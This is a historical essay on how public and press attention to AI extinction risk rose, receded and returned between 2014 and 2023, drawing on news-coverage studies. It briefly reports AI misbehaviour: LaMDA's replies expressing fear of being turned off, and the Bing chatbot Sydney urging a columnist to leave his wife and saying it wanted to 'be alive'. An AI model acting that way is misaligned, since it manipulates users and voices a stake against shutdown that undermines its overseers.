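The press treated Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, in much the same way. On 28 January a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his reply that he was "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to do many jobs first, which would be good if people managed the change well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. The headline of The Week's *Bill Gates* described AI as a threat to humans but left out his timescale. The article also reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had said days earlier that he did not believe AI presented any great risks. Horvitz had signed the open letter, so signing it did not prove that someone feared catastrophe.

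### Autonomous weapons and OpenAI

In July 2015 more than 1,000 researchers signed a second FLI letter, which called on the United Nations to support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Russell said in GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) that robots hunting people were repulsive and could turn the public against AI research. This danger is very different from Bostrom's, because a weapon can cause an atrocity even when it does exactly what its owner ordered. But Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed this letter too, as The Conversation's *Open letter* notes, and journalists used "killer robots" for both subjects.

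In December 2015, a group of engineers and investors founded OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reported in *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) that the new organisation wanted AI that "doesn't morph into killer robots". The founding statement, OpenAI (2015), doesn't mention robots. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the damage human-level AI could do was as hard to imagine as the good, and that a leading laboratory should put everyone's interests above its own. They wanted AI distributed as widely "as is possible safely", according to the version Conn (2015) reprinted at the time in *OpenAI Announced*; the text now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely". Musk, Sam Altman and other backers committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

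OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of AI and partly out of fear of Google. In a 2015 email to Musk, quoted by The Verge Today (2024), Altman wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If not, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk testified in April 2026, in the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he wanted a non-profit laboratory because Google's co-founder Larry Page was not alarmed enough about the risks, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. Altman's email is better evidence than Musk's testimony because he wrote it at the time, and because Musk had an interest in describing OpenAI's origins as charitable. However, Altman was pitching the idea to a man he knew to be worried.

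### Why the warnings spread when they did

The wave began before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Hawking and his co-authors had already published their warning, and Musk had spoken to CNBC. The book gave the warnings a detailed case that later speakers could recommend, as Musk did within weeks. The usual explanation, that Bostrom supplied an argument, celebrities made it news, and deep learning made it timely, therefore needs correcting on the book's role.

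An earlier episode shows that the argument alone was not enough to set off a wave of warnings. In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz and Selman led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main professional association. No comparable run of warnings followed, despite the front-page story in the *New York Times*. By 2014 programs had become much better at recognising speech and images, and Google had bought DeepMind that January. The *Independent* article began with self-driving cars, phone assistants and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and described an "arms race" of investment driving them. Famous people had also begun to give warnings. Because the technology and the speakers changed at about the same time, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

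Coverage of the open letter gives some evidence that fame drew attention to the warnings. Many of the world's most accomplished AI researchers had signed the letter, but news reports named Hawking and Musk in their opening lines. This made it easy to reply that physicists and rocket builders knew little about AI. *Popular Science* made that reply at length, although Russell, an AI researcher, had been among the first to give the warning.

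The warnings were also less independent than a newspaper reader might have supposed. Musk, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all advisers to CSER. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found both CSER and FLI and helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference. These ties do not make the wave a planned campaign, since Musk and Hawking gave their most famous warnings in answer to other people's questions. Their answers then gave audiences a reason to ask other celebrities about AI, as the Reddit user asked Gates.

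Hilgartner and Bosk's account of competition between public arenas fits this sequence better than the idea of a signal event. The subject moved from a few institutes to newspapers, then to a scientific conference, then to donors, and success in each helped it in the next. The advances of those years worked as their makers intended, so none made AI seem out of control.

### Overpopulation on Mars and the Luddite Award

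The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning research and was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. In February 2015 he told Splinter, for its article *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil "for the same reason" that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years people might be dying on a crowded Mars, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He saw no path from existing software to a malevolent machine, and thought human-level AI would need very different methods. As evidence he pointed to translation programs, which had processed more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

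Some of this criticism did not address Bostrom's argument. Ng told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that growing intelligence did not mean software was about to become sentient. Bostrom could agree, because he argued that even a machine without feelings is dangerous if it competently pursues the wrong goal.

The objection about time was harder to answer. If human-level AI was centuries away and would work on unknown principles, research in 2015 might be wasted. Hawking and his co-authors thought that a few decades' notice was a reason to start preparing, but that argument depends on human-level AI being decades away rather than centuries. Russell later answered the comparison to overcrowding on Mars in his book *Human Compatible*. Nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, but companies were trying to build human-level AI, which he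 likened to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

FLI looked for research that could begin at once. It funded projects on learning what people prefer by watching what they do, making AI systems explain their decisions, and helping those systems cope with situations their designers had not foreseen. Such work would be useful even if superintelligence never came. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation that added money to the programme, conceded in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety.

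Ng also called the talk of evil robots a distraction from jobs, and mentioned the 3.5 million American truck drivers whom self-driving vehicles might affect. This was an early form of the crowding-out claim. In 2015 jobs and the dangers of AI were often discussed together. Gates raised jobs in the same answer as superintelligence, and the Puerto Rico conference spent an afternoon on jobs. A year later Ng told an audience that he did not object to committees on the danger but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

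The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objected to the warnings because they might reduce investment. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, for the year's worst anti-technology idea, to the "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The coalition had won 27 per cent of an online vote among ten nominees. According to ITIF (2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, did not think Musk and Hawking were really Luddites, but he thought their language frightened politicians and the public, who might then support less research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* replied that the original Luddites had asked sensible questions about how they would feed their families, and that calling people Luddites does not answer their arguments. Atkinson's prediction also looked doubtful when he made it,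 because a month earlier people alarmed by AI had promised $1 billion to a laboratory that would build it.

### Money, researchers and a mostly absent public

On 1 July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and Musk contributed the rest. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications.

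AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations spent $1.75 million on reducing existential risk from superintelligence in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes. The estimate rises to about $3.3 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. The industry figures are rough because they are based on an assumed cost of $300,000 a year per researcher. Some of the growth came from researchers who left non-profits for better-paid posts at DeepMind or OpenAI, which raised spending more than it raised the amount of work. The field was still tiny at the end of 2016, when its largest technical group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had seven research fellows and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

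The change in AI safety's standing among scientists probably mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy described FLI's programme as the first set of grants meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. In 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened, and researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) took Russell's *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Private donors and companies paid for most of what outlived this wave, whereas the surviving programmes that Downs described were mostly the work of governments.

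There is little evidence that the wider public took part. Few of today's measures of public attention go back that far, and Fast and Horvitz's data cover only one newspaper and Reddit. The open letter's 11,000 signatures, though many for a scientific appeal, are few for a popular one. Musk testified that his brother called the topic "a buzzkill" and asked him to stop bringing up AI at parties.

Hardly anyone was trying to reach the public, either. FLI was run by volunteers and had no public relations professional working on its grants. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that the field did little outreach because its organisations feared framing the problem badly. Only 7 per cent of respondents named AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's first survey, in December 2022, even though ChatGPT was already out. Either the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had reached few people beyond readers of technology news,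 or most of those they reached had forgotten them.

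## Why did talk of existential risk recede between 2016 and 2021?

Newspapers wrote far more about AI between 2016 and 2021 than during the first wave, but a smaller share of that coverage seems to have been about extinction and loss of control. The number of articles about those dangers may well have kept rising.

### A smaller part of a bigger subject

By 2016 the share of *New York Times* articles that discussed AI was more than four times its 2009 level, according to Fast and Horvitz. They list "doomsday" among the keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups". In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis" rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, most sharply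 after 2022. This is a very loose measure of coverage of AI risk, because the two terms may be unrelated within an article.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles found by searching five American newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018. The articles were sampled in proportion to each newspaper's output in each year, and coders recorded the topics, risks and benefits in each one. Business was the main topic of more than a third. Nearly half mentioned some risk, most often the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs or threats to privacy. Articles tended to be vague about threats to human existence, but they described job losses and misuse more specifically than they described any benefit.

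The share of articles with "threat" among their topics was highest in 2018, the last year of the study, so these results do not show a steady decline. But the sample includes only 10 articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015, which makes it a poor guide to how 2018 compares with the first wave.

The better evidence of a fall comes from *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which searched 7.9 million articles from American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It used lists of phrases to identify four frames. The "killer robots" frame is mainly about autonomous weapons, but its phrases include "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control".

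| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2015 killer robots were almost as common a frame as competition, but by 2020 they were the rarest of the four. Part of this fall comes from growth in other kinds of article. More than two-fifths of the AI articles date from 2020, and a similar proportion came from press-release services such as PR Newswire. Companies announcing products such as accounting software have no reason to mention killer robots. The frame still appeared in 96 articles in 2020, nearly twice its yearly average for the period, but these made up a smaller share of the coverage.

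Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, examined the dangers that journalists did discuss in 5,423 articles about AI or big data, published by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between 2010 and 2021. Nguyen identified four main risks by reading articles, then used a program to search for words that indicated each one. Of the articles on AI, 20.4 per cent mentioned bias or discrimination, 20.0 per cent surveillance or invasion of privacy, 17.3 per cent cybersecurity, and 8.3 per cent misinformation. About 47 per cent mentioned at least one of the four, though often only in passing. Extinction was not one of the four risks, so the study cannot show whether talk of it fell. Nguyen was also looking for harms that people do with data, a focus that largely excludes superintelligence.

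Five explanations for the fall are common: attention moved to nearer harms, the media covered other news instead, no event pointed to loss of control, researchers avoided publicity, and the public had no product in which to see the progress. Only the first two describe a change after 2015. The other three were equally true in 2015, so they cannot explain why the share fell afterwards, although they may explain why it did not rise again.

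### Business first, then bias and privacy

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a program that courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with what they did over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both statements could be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally reliable for each will generally produce different error rates. Sixth Tone, a news site in Shanghai, cites the investigation as an example of the American press's interest in AI's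 discriminatory effects. Unlike a forecast of extinction, the story had identifiable victims, records that reporters could check and a company that had to answer.

Two more stories broke in March 2018. Journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress within weeks. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 (about 10 of 123) to 26.8 per cent in 2018 (about 38 of 142). A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling.

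That rise came too late to explain the initial fall. In 2017, two years after the killer-robots frame had peaked, only one article in twelve touched on ethics. Science and technology was the most common main topic in 2015, but business overtook it, accounting for about 42 per cent of articles in both 2016 and 2017. The gold-rush frame kept becoming more common until 2018. At first, then, extinction's share of AI coverage probably shrank more because of business stories than because of stories about bias or privacy. Companies had begun to sell AI widely, and reporters covered those companies. Bias and privacy then became the usual subjects of articles that discussed danger.

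Facial recognition kept public attention on AI's existing harms. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misjudged more than a third of darker-skinned women, while every program misjudged fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. San Francisco, Boston and Portland later banned uses of facial recognition, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits the bans to public pressure. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a workshop for which an analyst at the company Quid sorted a year's 3,661 news articles on AI ethics into seven themes. Facial recognition accounted for 13 per cent of the articles. In a similar count for 2020, published in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it accounted for 20 per cent of 3,047 articles. The search terms for 2020 included "human control",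 so articles about losing control of AI could have qualified, but the most-covered stories were about other topics, such as the European Commission's plans for AI policy.

The second most-covered story of 2020 was Gebru's departure from Google in December. She co-led the company's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which takes her side, Google approved the paper, then demanded that the researchers retract it, and when Gebru asked for an explanation, fired her and called it a resignation. The dispute could count as a signal event, but it taught the people it alarmed to distrust a company and gave them no particular reason to fear that its machines would escape control.

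### Events that might have started a wave

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that many experts had expected computers not to master for another decade. The match made the front page of the *New York Times*. The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy* reports that when the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost to it by half a point the next year, he complained that it was "improving too fast". AlphaGo chose whichever moves were most likely to win, regardless of the margin. Bostrom had warned about machines that pursue a goal this single-mindedly, but AlphaGo's goal was harmless and it had no power beyond the board, so most people could admire it as a triumph of engineering. American newspapers, however, were less likely than Chinese ones to present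 the program as unthreatening.

The Uber crash came closer to what Kasperson and colleagues mean by a signal event, because a machine had killed a stranger on a public road. Investigators found that the software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Because the danger came from the software's limited ability to recognise what was in front of it, the crash gave people a reason to doubt self-driving cars, but no reason to think that machines would soon outwit their makers.

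Musk also failed to revive the alarm. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before a disaster. He added that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Zuckerberg called such doomsday talk irresponsible in a live broadcast, and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. News organisations covered the exchange for several days, mostly as a quarrel between billionaires. Musk had a more powerful audience than in 2014 and much the same message, so his fame alone cannot have produced the first wave. The arenas model suggests that the warning drew more attention in 2014 because it was new.

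In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers who remembered the earlier headlines could reasonably have concluded that the company had raised a false alarm. Although OpenAI's founders had worried about superintelligence, its warning about GPT-2 concerned disinformation, which had preoccupied journalists since the American election of 2016.

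### Trump and COVID-19

Donald Trump's rise is a plausible cause, since his first campaign and presidency took up an enormous amount of news from 2016 onwards. This probably did not crowd AI out of the news, because coverage of AI as a whole grew, but Trump's presidency may have turned journalists from the distant future of AI towards its present politics. Imbrie and colleagues found that he was the person named most often in articles about competition in AI and about a world without work. Nguyen found that AI became more visible as a political subject from 2016, both within the United States and in the country's rivalry with China. However, the effect of Trump's presidency is hard to distinguish from that of AI's spread into business and government.

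COVID-19 probably did reduce coverage of AI's dangers. The count of articles on AI ethics was 17 per cent lower for 2020 than for the earlier year, although the two searches may have differed slightly. Nguyen found that mentions of the four data risks began to drop in 2020. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* records 8.5 per cent fewer mentions of AI on companies' calls with investors in 2020 than in 2019. But the pandemic arrived about four years after extinction's share began to fall, and it reduced coverage of bias and privacy as well. It may help explain why no new wave began in 2020 or 2021.

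### Researchers who addressed other researchers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money paid for training people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government. Videos for the public came later. In the online discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one researcher says they gave up much of their technical work for outreach only in 2022, after concluding that a surge of interest was coming. In 2017, AI Impacts had noted a fear of framing the problem badly. Together, this evidence suggests that advocates deliberately chose to persuade experts first.

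Some researchers and campaigners still spoke to the public about AI risk. In a 2016 survey, the median AI expert gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome of advanced AI, such as human extinction. The resulting paper was the sixteenth most discussed of 2017 according to Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research. In 2018 the survey's lead researcher, who also wrote *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, talked about AI risk on television and radio in Chile and felt optimistic about talking to the public. Some campaigners also used film, as in the 2017 short *Slaughterbots*. The public therefore had some interest in the subject, but there was no sustained effort to build on it.

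Efforts to persuade experts only partly succeeded. *Diary of a Doomer*, another researcher's memoir, describes how the field came to accept alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as a core technical problem. At first, professors told students it was a waste of time. A few years later, the usual attitude was that the problem was real but not an existential risk. A journalist who asked a typical expert about alignment in 2020 might therefore have heard about a difficult engineering problem and nothing about extinction.

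### Progress the public could not try

Language models improved a great deal between 2018 and 2021, but few people outside the field used one directly. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, in June 2020, but anyone who wanted to use it had to join a waiting list. Most people encountered AI in translation programs, voice assistants and social media feeds, which did not look like steps towards a machine that could do almost anything. Downs's claim that attention can move independently of real conditions fits these years well, because AI systems became more capable while the share of coverage about existential risk shrank.

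The lack of a public product cannot explain the fall, since the first wave began without one. It could well explain why no second wave came in the years that followed, but so could the lack of a frightening event or of a public campaign. These conditions appeared only one at a time during the period. AlphaGo was a spectacular advance that the public could not try, Musk gave a warning without any new development to point to, and OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used to produce fake news while withholding the full model. ChatGPT then gave the public a product, and open warnings of extinction followed within months. These changes came too close together for their timing to show which of them had been missing.

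## How did the release of ChatGPT lead to talk of extinction in 2023?

Newspapers began writing far more about AI within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Warnings of human extinction became prominent only about four months later. By then, a chatbot had behaved strangely in public, OpenAI had released a stronger model, and well-known researchers had called for a pause.

### One chatbot for engineers, another for everybody

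In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was testing, had become sentient, or able to feel. Tiku (2022) told his story in the *Washington Post* under the headline *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Lemoine had published his conversations with the program. In one of them, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive*, its replies expressed a fear of being turned off. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and said there was no evidence for his claim.

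Almost all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong to claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts", because LaMDA had learned from human conversations and was imitating them. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, suspected that the story spread partly because Google had already forced out Timnit Gebru, which made any suspension in its AI teams newsworthy. Lemoine made many people curious about chatbots, but he was worried about harm to LaMDA rather than harm from it. Readers couldn't try LaMDA for themselves, so they had to trust either Lemoine or the researchers who disagreed with him.

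Anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT, and more than a million people did in its first five days. *Hallucinating a political future* (Yadlin and Marciano, 2024) links its immediate popularity to how easy it was for people without technical training to use. In a Dutch survey reported in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), 56 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT by January or February 2023. The figure was probably close to nine in ten by the autumn, judging by how many of the remaining respondents learned of it between survey rounds.

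ChatGPT got much more coverage than virtual reality or deepfakes. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested to Columbia Journalism Review that one reason was reporters' personal interest in a program that wrote passable articles. In the first weeks, people worried mostly about cheating at school, the program's confident mistakes and lost jobs.

### Sydney and GPT-4

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, often stopped behaving like a polite assistant in long conversations. During a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it wrote that it loved him, that he should leave his wife and, according to Analytics India Magazine, that it wanted to "be alive". Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, saying that long ones could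 confuse the model.

Sydney was closer to what Kasperson and colleagues call a signal event than anything in the first wave. It did little harm, but it showed that one of the world's largest companies had released a product without knowing how it would behave. Experts could explain its replies as imitations of human writing, much as they had with LaMDA's. That explanation addressed whether the program had feelings, but it was less reassuring about control, because a program can act against its makers' wishes without feeling anything.

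OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates in a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, whereas the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, before ChatGPT came out, but the public saw the two released fifteen weeks apart, which made progress look faster than it was. GPT-4 shifted concern from one odd chatbot to what the next model would be able to do.

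In separate *New York Times* essays that month, the journalist Ezra Klein and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing with two co-authors, wrote that many AI experts thought the technology might threaten humanity's existence. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) count both essays among the pieces that brought existential risk into the debate.

### A pause, or a shutdown

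The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild letter of 2015, published a much more demanding one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They asked whether people ought to let machines flood the news with propaganda, to automate every job, or to develop minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and also the paper on the dangers of language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors replied that attention should instead go to concrete harms that were already happening.

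The letter is dated 22 March but made the news a week later. Kahn (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio signed that day. Any effect on search data would therefore appear about a week after the printed date. The number of signatories later reached 31,810, almost three times that of the 2015 letter. No leading laboratory paused, but the letter gave the public a specific proposal to support or oppose, whereas the signatories of 2015 had asked only for research.

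Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) demanded an indefinite worldwide halt. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that if development continued, "everyone will die". The next day, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction. Yudkowsky had stated plainly what the letter had raised only as a question, and his demands made its six-month pause look moderate.

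### Warnings from the builders

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Critics had dismissed Hawking and Musk as outsiders, but they could not say the same of Hinton, whose research underlay the systems he was warning about. His resignation also resembled one of Kasperson and colleagues' examples of a signal event, an official resigning for reasons of conscience. But Hinton added that Google had acted responsibly, which gave the public less reason to infer that the company was hiding something.

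Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a United States Senate committee on 16 May and proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply, and Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". The hearing made AI risk a subject for legislators, but it also showed that it was still hard to get talk of extinction taken literally two weeks before the extinction statement.

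On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Because it proposed no remedy, people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Reporters, who had misread the 2015 letter, also had little room to misread this statement.

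A commentary republished by OODA Loop, a technology news site, describes talk of AI moving in six months from chatbots that write "funny sea shanties" to AI that could end humanity. It also reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said "ghost stories are contagious", and that Meta's AI leaders called the fears ridiculous. Other critics suspected the companies of using the warnings for their own benefit.

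### How the news changed

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage from the six months after. It uses 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. A program labelled each phrase in the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation it describes. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for instance, the program marks the warning, who gives it and what it is about. Linguists call such situations frames, a different sense of the word from the angle of a news story.

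| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Warnings per 10,000 labelled frames | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| References to leaders per 10,000 labelled frames | 62 | 106 |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

The study's abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages show a rise of about six times. The researchers found their articles through Google, whose search results may favour recent ones, which would exaggerate the increase. Coverage clearly rose, however. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) reports that coverage of AI in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* peaked in 2019 and declined before surging in 2023, so the surge was not just the continuation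 of a rising trend.

AI coverage also spread to outlets that had published little of it. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in Ryazanov and colleagues' collection date from before the release, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew roughly tenfold. The number of warnings in sentences about AI rose from 37 to 845, so someone who read all the news on these sites would have seen them about 23 times as often as before. Within AI coverage alone, warnings became three times as frequent.

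Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Most of the change came from particular misuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. Vague threats, with no indication of what AI might do or to whom, roughly doubled, to between 28 and 30.5 per cent of the sample. The number of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what humans can, rose from 15 to 100, but their share of articles did not increase. On this evidence, coverage in the early months of the wave was mainly about what people might do with chatbots. However, the collection ends on 31 May, one day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all of the coverage that followed.

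Bleich and Star (2024), in *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, searched the same three American newspapers from 1980 through 2023 for the words "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". They removed articles about religion and entertainment, which left 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent until 2015, and in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time. Its near-absence during the first wave is another sign that the wave was narrow. Bleich and Star's account in The Conversation gives no yearly figures, so it doesn't show how large AI's lead was in 2023. The count also doesn't distinguish columnists who feared an AI apocalypse from those who made fun of the idea.

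### Who led the debate

Ryazanov and colleagues found that quotations and references to people in power each took up a larger share of the coverage after ChatGPT's release. Those references include company executives as well as politicians, so the increase does not show that politicians led the debate. Politicians did not lead it in Sweden, where Bruinsma and colleagues searched opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, and politicians at most 14. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, and those about short-term risks, such as bias and unemployment, grew most.

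Only 11 of the 74 pieces were about long-term or existential risks. Academics wrote eight of these, one mathematician wrote four, and no politician or computer scientist wrote any. One of the 11, published in February 2023, accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, more than a month before the pause letter made the news. The numbers are small, and opinion pages favour people who like to write for newspapers, but the counts are evidence against the idea that existential risk dominated every country's debate in 2023.

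News pages were also more sceptical than critics of "AI hype" often assume. João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary of their results, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT but treated the future of AI as uncertain and contested. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also presented its arrival as unavoidable, which Magalhães thinks left too little room for people who wanted to resist it. If he is right, readers learned both to fear AI and to regard it as inevitable, which is a poor basis for a lasting campaign against it.

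### Why ordinary people heard the warnings this time

Using ChatGPT made AI more real to people without making most of them afraid. In 2015 newspaper readers had to imagine a machine that could write an essay or argue about philosophy, but in 2023 millions of people had one on their phones. That made it harder to believe that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Still, Dubèl and colleagues found no panic among their Dutch respondents, who during 2023 came to expect ChatGPT to have a slightly smaller and slightly more positive effect on society. Respondents who saw more news about ChatGPT were more likely to learn that it existed, but their opinion of its effects did not change. The survey was about ChatGPT, while Hinton and Yudkowsky were worried about its successors. A person could enjoy using ChatGPT and also take it as proof that the technology was advancing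 quickly, which made warnings about the next generation more believable.

The second reason was that the people building AI gave the warnings themselves. Hinton, Bengio and DeepMind's founders had also signed the 2015 letter, but reporters led their stories with Hawking and Musk. By May 2023, those giving warnings included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT millions of people were using. Chief executives rarely tell the public that their industry's work might kill everyone, so this was news whether or not people believed him.

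Events also followed one another quickly. GPT-4's launch, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement all came within eleven weeks. The longest gap, between the letter and the resignation, was about a month, so each event gave editors a new reason to cover the subject before they had dropped it. The warnings of 2014 had mostly been remarks in interviews, often months apart. In the arenas model, the subject stayed in the newspapers because it was also getting attention elsewhere, in laboratories and then in the Senate.

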